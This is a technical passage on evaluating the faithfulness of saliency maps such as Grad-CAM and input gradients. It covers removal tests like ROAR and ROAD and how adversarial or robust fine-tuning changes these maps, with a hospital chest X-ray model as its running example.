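3. For each fraction, train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
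4. Average five training runs, and compare the result with a random ranking and with a simple edge detector.

A map scores better when the new network's accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues first checked this measure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good, but with retraining it held until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone. On photographs, input gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

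ROAR is a poor way to compare two particular models, because the accuracy it reports comes from a newly trained network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network isn't the explained one, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more of an indicator of the dataset's key features. Suppose the hospital's reference model relies on the left lung and the fine-tuned model on the right, and the disease is visible in both. If one lung is removed from the images, the new network learns from the other and its accuracy hardly falls, so both maps would get a poor score even though both may be faithful.

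The shape of the removed region also affects the result. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on only the black-and-white masks of removed pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full pictures. A retrained network can therefore recognise the class from the outline of the removed region, which makes a map that traces the object look worse than it is.

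Smooth maps have an advantage in ROAR. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a bird dataset. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed random single pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle, though neither choice depends on any model. They then blurred the maps of various attribution methods, which can't add information about the model, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did well in ROAR on CIFAR-10, and smoothing another method's maps raised their score to a similar level. So if robust fine-tuning made a model's maps smoother, their ROAR score might improve even if they had become no more faithful.

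Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. In their example, each image has two random pixels, and the label equals the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel higher gets the best possible score, whatever the model does. If a model mistakenly relied on the second pixel, a faithful map would rank that pixel higher and get the worst possible score, because the label can still be read from the first pixel after the second is removed.

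### Removing pixels without retraining

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (remove and debias), keeps the original model and tries to make the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds slight noise, so that a network can't easily recognise the filled pixels, and measures the model's accuracy on the filled-in images.

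One can remove the most relevant pixels first, which should lower accuracy, or the least relevant first, which should not. A good map should do well in both orders. When Rong and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (a correlation of 0.01 without retraining). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.58. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so they dropped the retraining. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

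ROAD still favours smooth maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. The results of removal tests in general also depend on what fills the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the filling, which included noise, a constant colour and local averages. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore uses two fillings.

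The filling that replaces removed pixels can itself contribute to the network's prediction. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, searched a photograph of an ibex for small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to recognise the animal when a constant colour or similar filling covered the rest. With each of the four fillings they show, the pixels they found included no part of the ibex. They also found that no filling was consistently the best for a given model or dataset. They instead propose switching off the activations that depend on the removed region, which requires no filling. This method needs access to the network's internals, and activations at the edge of the region still combine information from removed and remaining pixels.

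Even with a good filling, two models' removal scores aren't comparable if one model tolerates damage better, and robust fine-tuning is meant to produce that difference. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images, half of which had one random patch missing. Its accuracy on intact images hardly changed, from 76.1% to 76.9%. When each image lacked the patch whose removal did the most harm, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. Removing that patch therefore lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points before fine-tuning and 23 after. Even a perfect map, which would always choose that patch, would have a removal score a third lower for the fine-tuned model.

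The problem is probably worse when the hospital uses ROAD, because ROAD fills in the removed pixels with what amounts to local blur and some noise. A model fine-tuned on blurred or noisy scans was trained on similar damage, so its accuracy may fall less regardless of how good its maps are.

Hesse and colleagues propose a score that is less affected by this. They divide each image into patches, delete one patch at a time and record how far the correct class's logit falls. They then compute the Spearman correlation between these falls and the amount of attribution in each patch. If fine-tuning halved every fall, the score would stay the same because their order would not change. Infidelity, a common measure that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes, does depend on the scale of the logits. It averages the squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual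 change, so doubling a model's logits and attributions quadruples it.

In a comparison of 23 attribution methods done this way, networks designed to be explainable scored higher than standard ones. Signed attributions often scored higher than their absolute values, which is another reason to save signed maps.

Before scoring a model, however, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune it on images with missing patches so that the damage is familiar. They found that this barely reduced accuracy, but it would defeat the hospital's purpose, because the reference model would itself become a model fine-tuned for robustness. The hospital could skip this step and accept that the damaged images are unfamiliar. The score can also be unreliable for a very robust model, because if no single patch matters much, the falls are all close to zero and their order is mostly noise.

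### A crossed removal test

The following test is a suggestion of this text, not an established procedure. It removes the pixels chosen by the old map from the new model's input and the pixels chosen by the new map from the old model's input, and it compares the results within each model. The hospital would proceed as follows:

1. For each scan, mark the hottest 20% of the pixels in the reference model's map, and do the same in the fine-tuned model's map.
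2. Make one copy of the scan without the first set of pixels and another without the second, using the same filling.
3. Run both models on both copies and record the loss of accuracy compared with the intact scan.
4. As a control, repeat this with sets of pixels taken from the two models' maps of an unrelated scan.

Suppose the losses, in percentage points, are the following invented numbers. For simplicity, both controls cost each model the same.

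| Model | Old map's pixels removed | New map's pixels removed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned | 9 | 15 | 5 |

Within each row, removing the pixels picked by the model's own map does more damage than removing those picked by the other model's map. The maps therefore seem to have changed because the models use different evidence. An ordinary removal test, which tests each model only with its own map, would compare losses of 30 and 15 and suggest that the new map is half as good. But the fine-tuned model also loses half as much as the original when the pixels come from an unrelated scan, so its smaller loss doesn't by itself show that the new map is worse.

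If the fine-tuned model had lost 15 points when the old map's pixels were removed and 9 when the new map's were, the old map would still describe the model better than the new one. Showing the radiologist the new map would then be misleading. Equal losses would be ambiguous, because the model might use both regions or be able to replace either one with evidence from elsewhere in the scan.

Comparing maps within one model cancels that model's general tolerance of damage, but does not remove every bias of removal tests. Removing the pixels selected by a smoother map leaves a more compact hole, which may do more harm. The control therefore needs maps from both models, and the loss from each map should be judged against the control of the same kind. It is also worth filling the removed pixels in at least two ways.

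The test has little power when the maps largely overlap. If each set covers 20% of the scan and their IoU is 0.69, the value from the chest X-ray comparison, only 3.7% of the pixels belong to the old set alone and 3.7% to the new set alone. Removing only those pixels can reveal a difference that the shared region would otherwise hide, but the shared region may then be enough for the model to make its prediction.

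### Planted cues

In a planted-cue test, researchers build the evidence into the data, so they know which parts of an image can matter. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data with 4 informative features is a simple case. Hesse and colleagues name two image datasets of this kind, an8Flower and FunnyBirds. In an8Flower, the features that identify each class are known. In FunnyBirds, researchers delete individual parts of artificial birds to find out which ones a model needs. According to Hesse and colleagues, FunnyBirds avoids both unfamiliar test images and information leaking through masks. Its scores can also be compared between models. The drawback is that the images aren't natural.

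A model may not use a cue even if the cue predicts the label. The hospital could print a small square on every tuberculosis scan in a training set and on no other scan, but the model might still learn from the lungs. To find out whether the model uses the square, the hospital has to add and remove it in test scans and check whether the prediction changes. The training set includes scans with and without the square, so this test doesn't create the strange images that a removal test does.

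The hospital could then fine-tune two copies of this model on noisy scans. The square still marks tuberculosis in the first copy's training set but appears at random in the second's, so relying on it no longer helps there. If adding and removing the square confirms that only the first copy still uses it, a faithful map should keep highlighting the square in the first copy and stop doing so in the second. A method whose maps stay the same in both copies can't detect that the second has stopped using the square. If the maps stop highlighting the square in both copies, the method wrongly indicates that the first has stopped using it too.

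The result applies most directly to cues like the printed square, which is compact, sharp-edged and always equally visible. A faint lesion may instead be spread over many cells of the feature map. Robust fine-tuning can also affect the square and the lesion differently, since noise may hide a lesion but leave the square easy to see. A more demanding test would replace the square with a faint texture in the lung, at several levels of contrast, and check at each level whether the model still responds to it and whether the map still shows it.

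## Why adversarial training alters input gradients

Adversarial training affects the input gradient, even though its objective contains no term for heatmaps. The attacks used in training follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so training can weaken them only by changing how the loss responds to the pixels. For small perturbations, a short calculation gives the direction of this change.

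### The penalty on the gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels of an image $x$. Suppose the attack may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, which makes it a maximum-norm attack. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss is almost linear around the image:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attack can choose each $\delta_i$ separately. It does most harm by adding $\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and subtracting $\varepsilon$ where it is negative, so each pixel contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$:

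$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|\;=\;L(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$$

Training on attacked images roughly minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

Tiny derivatives can add up to a large penalty. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the derivative at each is either 0.001 or −0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 4/255, the attack raises the loss by about 2.4, enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 99% to about 9%. If the signs of the changes were random, most contributions would cancel and the loss would typically change by only 0.006.

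The norm in the penalty depends on which norm limits the attack. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the general rule that training against an attack limited in $\ell_p$ norm penalises the gradient's dual norm, which is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p+1/q=1$. Training against an L2 attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, therefore penalises the Euclidean length of the gradient.

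This difference affects the map. A gradient of Euclidean length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it is concentrated on a single pixel, and 100 if it is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels. Training against an L2 attack penalises both gradients equally, but training against a maximum-norm attack penalises the spread-out one a hundred times as much.

Training on the hospital's noisy copies has a weaker effect. Random noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so its first-order effect averages out. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, note that with infinitely many noise samples, training with slight normally distributed noise is equivalent to penalising the gradient's norm. This is again the Euclidean norm, so fine-tuning on noise should shrink gradients, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make them sparser.

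### Where the approximation fails

For larger perturbations, the curvature of the loss also matters. Where the gradient is zero but the loss curves upwards, the first-order formula predicts no increase in loss, even though a perturbation would increase it. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) includes the next term of the expansion, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) states the equivalence between a one-step attack and the L1 penalty only up to terms of order $\varepsilon^2$.

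An attack with several steps can also find points away from the original image where the loss is steep, so training against it constrains the gradient throughout the neighbourhood. A gradient penalty at the training images constrains it less. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) cites the objection that such a penalty constrains the model only very near those images and doesn't solve the problem of adversarial perturbations.

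Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are more optimistic about the first-order approximation. In their experiments, its predictions closely matched the measured damage, and gradient penalties helped even against multi-step attacks. They also found that gradient norms differed greatly between training and test images, and suggest that outside the training set, a network's gradients may revert to resembling those of an untrained network. The radiologist looks at maps of new scans, and well-behaved gradients on the training scans don't guarantee well-behaved gradients on those.

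There is also a gap between the gradient that the attack uses and the one that a map usually shows. The attack uses the loss, while the map normally uses the class logit. With two classes, $c$ and $c'$, and the correct class $c$, the relation is:

$$\nabla L=-(1-p_c)\,\big(\nabla y^c-\nabla y^{c'}\big)$$

If the probability of the correct class rises from 90% to 99%, the loss gradient becomes ten times smaller even if the logit gradients stay the same. Any component that both logit gradients share also cancels in the loss gradient. The derivation therefore applies directly to maps of the loss, but only indirectly to maps of one logit.

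### Why robust gradients look like the object

Input-gradient maps of ordinary classifiers look mostly like noise. According to Srinivas and colleagues' history of the subject, Tsipras and colleagues first reported that the maps of robust models agree much better with what people see in the image. Santurkar and colleagues then found that changing an image step by step along a robust model's gradients turns it into a rough picture of a chosen class. Kaur and colleagues named the effect "perceptually-aligned gradients" and also found it in models made robust with random noise. Zhang and Zhu observed that robust models' maps were also sparser and concentrated more on shapes and contours.

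Sparsity and resemblance to the object are different properties, and the proposed explanations don't all address both.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the resemblance by alignment between the gradient and the image. Take a linear classifier that assigns one of two classes by the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle$, the sum of the pixel values times their weights $z$. The gradient is $z$ for every image. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is:

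$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\angle(x,z)|$$

For a given image, the distance to the decision boundary can grow only if the gradient points more nearly in the same direction as the image, or in the opposite direction. A more robust linear classifier therefore has a gradient that looks more like the image or its negative.

A similar equality holds in a ReLU network without biases if one uses the gradient of the difference between the top logit and its nearest rival, and estimates distance from a linear approximation. Biases add a term that can weaken the relation. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 35 epochs with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, testing seven penalty strengths. Median alignment rose with median robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off.

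Alignment isn't the same as a good explanation. Alignment changes if one shifts or normalises the pixel values, and a pixel with value zero adds nothing to $\langle x,z\rangle$. On a chest X-ray where black is zero, a gradient that correctly highlights a black region doesn't increase alignment by doing so.

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays. Srinivas and colleagues treat them as a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all arrays. A classifier has to respond to changes along this surface, since those turn one realistic image into another, but its accuracy on real images doesn't depend on how it responds to changes that lead off the surface. A robustness penalty can remove the response to off-surface changes without raising the training loss. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, a model is insensitive to these changes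 exactly when its gradient lies along the surface. Such a gradient can look like part of a real image.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, each at a range of strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As robustness training became stronger, the networks first became less sensitive to noise that led off the surface, while their sensitivity to noise along it hardly changed. At the strongest settings, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

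They also compared the input gradients with gradients from a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients point towards more typical images. The similarity was highest at intermediate robustness and declined as robustness increased further, so more robust training does not always improve the maps.

In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues saw a similar pattern on photographs of skin lesions. The gradient maps of models trained with L2 attacks of size 4 and 7 looked more coherent to them than those of the standard model, but noise began to appear at size 9. Some of the robust models' maps also highlighted hairs or dark areas instead of the lesion.

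The theory is consistent with such artefacts. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight the parts of an image that carry information about the class, which they call the signal. If the text label in the corner of the hospital's scans predicts the diagnosis, it is part of the signal. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training makes a model insensitive to changes off the surface, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier.

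*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives a related account for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does. When such a network is trained with a loss based on optimal transport, its gradients point towards the closest real image of another class.

### Why robust gradients are sparse

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analyse models with one layer, where the L1 result needs no approximation. For labels $y=\pm1$, weights $w$ and a loss of the form $g(-y\langle w,x\rangle)$ with $g$ non-decreasing, the loss under a maximum-norm attack is exactly:

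$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

In each training step, a feature's association with the label increases its weight, and the attack moves the weight towards zero by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under some assumptions, the weights of features whose association is weaker than $\varepsilon$ shrink on average. Many weak features together can help the model classify clean images, but an attack can shift all of them towards the wrong label at once.

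Chalasani and colleagues found the same effect in convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A suitable $\varepsilon$ made the attributions sparser with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. A direct L1 penalty on the weights worked almost as well in logistic regression but much worse in the convolutional networks, so sparse attributions in deep networks need not come from sparse weights.

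*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to two-layer ReLU networks. Lunk and colleagues let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while $\varepsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. They prove that, among the classifiers that are optimal on the data, training then leads towards one with the smallest sum of the average L1 norm of its input gradient and a measure of its complexity. The proof covers two-class problems, with a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses.

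In addition to the proof, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and measured pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Training with larger attacks gave sparser gradients and the usual loss of clean accuracy, but even small attacks increased sparsity while keeping accuracy comparable to standard training. One of their measures, Hoyer sparsity, does not depend on the gradient's overall size. This matters because a count of values below a fixed threshold also rises when every value shrinks by the same factor, which leaves a rescaled heatmap unchanged. The gradients were sparse only in the sense that most values were close to zero, and very few were exactly zero.

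With L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as the attacks grew. This fits the dual-norm rule and is good evidence that the maximum-norm limit causes the sparsity. It also suggests that sparsity can't be the whole reason robust gradients resemble the object, because Srinivas and colleagues observed that resemblance with L2 attacks, and Etmann and colleagues observed it with a Euclidean penalty. Alignment and off-manifold robustness are better candidates, and they are compatible with each other.

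### Why Grad-CAM may behave differently

The input gradient combines two kinds of derivative, while Grad-CAM uses only one of them. By the chain rule, the gradient of the class logit at pixel $p$ is:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_p}=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\;\frac{\partial A^k_{ij}}{\partial x_p}$$

The first factor describes how the logit depends on the feature maps, and Grad-CAM averages it to get the channel weights. The second describes how the feature maps depend on the pixels, and Grad-CAM doesn't use it. Adversarial training can make the input gradient smaller and sparser by changing the second factor alone.

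Suppose the activation of one cell is $x_1+0.2x_2+0.2x_3$, and the normalised pixel values are 2, 1 and −1, so the activation is 2. If robust training removes the two small weights, the activation is still 2, but the gradient changes from (1, 0.2, 0.2) to (1, 0, 0). The input-gradient map becomes sparser, and the Grad-CAM map stays the same.

In a network with average pooling and a linear head, the first factor is the same for every cell of a channel, so it can't become sparse across positions. Only the activations determine where the map is hot. The map's grid is also too coarse to show where within a cell the evidence lies.

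Margeloiu and colleagues offer a hint that the early layers matter most for the input gradient. When they fine-tuned the last layers of an adversarially trained network with standard training, the gradient maps became less noisy. They suggest that robust low-level features in the first layers make the maps coherent. If so, much of the improvement comes from the factor that Grad-CAM leaves out.

Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to hidden features, so adversarial training that perturbs those features is closer to it than training that perturbs pixels. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) shows that perturbing the features penalises the L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to them. With average pooling, such a penalty at the last convolutional layer favours reliance on fewer channels, but these may still be active over a large area.

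Adversarial training can change Grad-CAM maps because it alters activations as well as input gradients. Grad-CAM's pointing-game score rose after adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP. But the L1 result doesn't predict whether the highlighted region will move, spread or shrink.

### Sparsity and stability on three datasets

In a March 2026 experiment, adversarial training made input-gradient maps more stable in one sense and less stable in another. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained each network naturally, adversarially, and adversarially with an extra block that smooths the feature maps after the first layer or block. The smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood.

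They tested input gradients (Vanilla Gradient, VG) and Integrated Gradients (IG), but no CAM method. The Gini index measures sparsity and runs from 0, when every pixel has the same attribution, to nearly 1, when a single pixel has all the attribution. Lower output instability is better. A higher ROAD score is also better, and here it means a larger fall in the model's output.

| Dataset and training | Gini, VG | Gini, IG | Output instability, VG | Output instability, IG | ROAD, VG | ROAD, IG |
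|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, natural | 0.54 | 0.77 | 11.03 | 7.26 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.74 | 0.83 | 13.12 | 9.19 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, smoothed | 0.73 | 0.82 | 11.77 | 8.56 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 0.49 | 0.61 | 2.33 | 4.25 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.68 | 0.71 | 2.55 | 4.48 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.54 | 4.16 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
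| ImageNette, natural | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.74 | 5.56 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 0.53 | 0.66 | 2.88 | 5.60 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| ImageNette, smoothed | 0.54 | 0.67 | 2.77 | 5.59 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training increased sparsity on every dataset, but only slightly on ImageNette. The training attack there could change each pixel by at most 1/255, compared with 0.1 (about 25/255) on the other two datasets. The ImageNette networks therefore learned to withstand only very weak attacks, which may explain the small gain in sparsity, although the images and the network also differ.

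To measure input stability, the researchers added noise to each image, kept only the noisy copies whose prediction was unchanged, and computed the SSIM between the original image's map and the noisy copy's map. Natural training gave the least stable maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training improved the SSIM, and smoothing improved it further. Some of the gain may come from the maps' sparsity, because SSIM is high wherever both maps are nearly blank.

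Output instability relates the change in the map to the change in the logits. With $\phi$ for the map and $z$ for the logits, it is:

$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\big\lVert(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum is over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means the map can change considerably while the logits change very little. The researchers conclude that adversarial training can worsen this kind of stability.

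This conclusion calls for caution because robust training is meant to shrink the denominator, the change in logits. Suppose a nearby image changes the natural model's map by 0.6 and its logits by 0.3, giving an instability of 2. If the robust model's map changes by 0.3 and its logits by 0.1, its instability is 3, even though its map changed half as much. The numerator also divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original attribution, so a negligible change at a nearly blank pixel can count as a large relative change, and sparser maps have more such pixels. The rise from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 could therefore occur without any visible loss of stability.

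Smoothing reduced instability for both methods on Fashion-MNIST, though not to the level of natural training. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed instability for input gradients (2.55 to 2.54) but brought it below the level of natural training for Integrated Gradients. The weighted average in these tests is a Gaussian filter. Replacing it with a plain mean or a median kept most of the gain in sparsity but had mixed effects on output instability. On ImageNette, both alternatives lowered instability more than the Gaussian filter did (to 2.52 and 2.55 for input gradients). For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, they raised it from 9.19 without smoothing to 10.18 and 11.94. People rated the maps from the models with Gaussian smoothing highest.

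The ROAD scores mostly stayed level or rose after adversarial training, with a drop of 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers take this as evidence that the maps remain faithful. But the three versions of a network may tolerate missing pixels differently, and ROAD favours smooth maps, so the scores are weak evidence for comparing faithfulness across versions. None of the experiment's measures compares the natural model's map with the adversarially trained model's map of the same image.

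The researchers also connect stability to curvature. The faster the gradient changes from point to point, the more a small perturbation can change the map. They work this out for a model with a single layer, $f(x)=H(\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. Its input gradient is $H'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,w$, so:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert\;\le\;\sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

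For Integrated Gradients with baseline image $u$, the factor multiplying $\lVert x'-x\rVert$ becomes $\sup|H'|\,\lVert w\rVert+\tfrac12\sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x-u\rVert$. Smaller weights and a less curved activation function therefore make both kinds of map more stable.

The single-layer assumption leaves out most of what matters for a heatmap, because it makes the input gradient a multiple of $w$ for every image. With an increasing activation function such as the sigmoid, only the gradient's size varies between images, so every image has the same heatmap after rescaling. In a deep ReLU network, different neurons are active for different images, so the pattern changes too. The slope of a ReLU also jumps at zero, so $H''$ doesn't exist there and the bound doesn't apply.

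## What studies of robust fine-tuning found when they compared maps

Six searches of machine-learning preprints found no study that fine-tuned a classifier for robustness and scored its old Grad-CAM maps against its new ones on the same images. The searches didn't cover medical databases such as PubMed, so one may exist there. This comparison would be the most direct way to learn where Grad-CAM's highlighted region ends up, which can't be predicted from the theory of why adversarial training changes input gradients. Researchers have instead measured the quality of the maps and their stability when the input changes. Some of the gains in quality are so large that the maps must have changed.

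### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP adversarially to improve its maps, with robustness as a secondary benefit. Classifying an image by its closest class name, as CLIP does, is zero-shot classification, because nobody has to train a classifier for those classes. They left CLIP's text encoder alone and trained the image encoder $f_\theta$ with this objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_x\;\max_\delta\;\Big[\tfrac12\big\lVert\mathbb{E}_z\,f_\theta(x+z+\delta)-I_x\big\rVert^2-h(\delta)\Big]$$

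$I_x$ is the original encoder's vector for the clean image, $\delta$ is the attack's perturbation, $z$ is slight Gaussian noise, and $h$ is a penalty on the size of the perturbation. The training is meant to keep each image's vector close to the original. If a vector moves by at most $\lambda$, its similarity to any class name changes by at most $\lambda$, so the original text encoder still works. The training requires no labels or captions.

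Without the noise, the original encoder's vectors would match their targets exactly, so the loss and its gradient would be zero and training would stall at the start. A control run with this objective on clean images, without noise, would therefore leave the encoder almost unchanged. Any change in the maps thus comes from the attack or the noise, and a run with noise alone could separate their effects.

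Gong and colleagues chose $h$ to make the gradients sparse. By the dual-norm argument, a limit on the perturbation acts as a penalty on the input gradient, and here that penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the following function over the gradient's entries $u$:

$$H_\eta(u)=\begin{cases}u^2/(2\eta)&\text{if }|u|\le\eta\\ |u|-\eta/2&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is almost the L1 penalty for large entries and a smooth curve near zero. The matching $h$ is $\frac{\eta}{2\varepsilon}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and infinite otherwise. So the attack is an ordinary maximum-norm attack with an extra penalty on the squared length of the perturbation $\delta$. The gradient is that of the similarity score, averaged over the noise and multiplied by how far the score has moved from its original value.

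Gong and colleagues prove that the attack in this approximation differs from the exact one by a relative error of at most $5/(2\mu\sigma^2)$, where $\mu=\eta/\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. In their main experiment, $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are both 1/255 and $\varepsilon$ is 4/255, so the bound is about 650,000. This is too large to be useful, so the evidence for the method comes from the measurements.

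The main experiment fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a transformer version of CLIP, for two epochs on ImageNet's training images. The table gives the pointing-game score and the average share of the heat that falls on the object, before and after fine-tuning.

| Output explained | Method | Pointing game (%) | Heat on the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the class name | Input gradient | 25.8 → 71.2 | 31.3 → 54.0 |
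| Similarity to the class name | Grad-CAM | 51.0 → 74.0 | 43.7 → 63.8 |
| Similarity to the class name | Grad-ECLIP | 86.6 → 87.4 | 60.5 → 62.8 |
| New linear classifier | Input gradient | 27.8 → 65.8 | 32.6 → 51.2 |
| New linear classifier | Grad-CAM | 33.3 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 37.0 |

These results measure map quality, but they also set a minimum on how much the maps changed. In zero-shot use, Grad-CAM's share of heat on the object rose by 20 percentage points, so on average at least a fifth of the heat moved. For input gradients, the peak moved onto the object in at least 5,600 of the 12,419 images. The maps were clearly not preserved in the sense of map agreement.

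Gong and colleagues conclude that the original CLIP relied on patterns that people can't make out, and that the fine-tuned model uses more understandable ones. But the original model may have used the object all along, and its Grad-CAM maps may have failed to reflect this. Maps from Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method designed for transformer versions of CLIP, already peaked on the object in 86.6% of the images before fine-tuning. Grad-ECLIP may also produce sensible-looking maps whatever the model uses. Mask scores can't show which explanation is right.

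With the new linear classifier, Grad-CAM's pointing score rose by only 0.3 points, a net gain of about 37 images, though results may have changed on many more. The choice of classifier had a large effect. On the original encoder, Grad-CAM scored 51.0% with class names and 33.3% with the linear classifier, and on the fine-tuned encoder the gap was 40 points. The hospital's network has a trained linear head, so the last row of the table fits its situation better than the much more impressive second row.

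Input gradients improved greatly with both kinds of output. The fine-tuning may have mainly changed how the features depend on the pixels, which Grad-CAM leaves out, but that can't fully explain the results because Grad-CAM did improve in zero-shot use.

### How far the CLIP results generalise

The sparsity penalty seems to matter less than adversarial fine-tuning in general. Gong and colleagues compared their method, which includes the penalty, with FARE, an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder only for robustness. Grad-CAM's pointing score was 70.1% with FARE and 74.3% with their method, while input gradients scored 30.1% and 33.2%, respectively. Zero-shot accuracy was nearly equal. These results suggest that ordinary robust fine-tuning can produce most of the improvement in Grad-CAM.

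The comparison also shows that the 71.2% for input gradients is not typical. With the paper's own method, input gradients scored only 28.9% and Grad-CAM 60.4% on a ViT-L/14 fine-tuned with captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. The lower input-gradient score is probably due to the larger network. Adding the captions to the objective raised the score for input gradients to 49.1% but slightly lowered Grad-CAM's, to 58.0%. The paper gives no scores for the original network in either comparison, so the size of the gain over it is unknown.

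They also ran ROAR, which removes the highlighted pixels and retrains the network, on three image collections. Accuracy fell faster with maps from the fine-tuned encoder, for both input gradients and Grad-CAM, in zero-shot use and with a linear classifier. They take this as evidence that the encoder focuses on more important features. That is uncertain because ROAR tends to give smooth maps better scores, and because the retrained network isn't the one the maps explain. But the result implies that fine-tuning changed how Grad-CAM ranked the pixels even with a linear classifier, where the pointing game had shown almost no difference.

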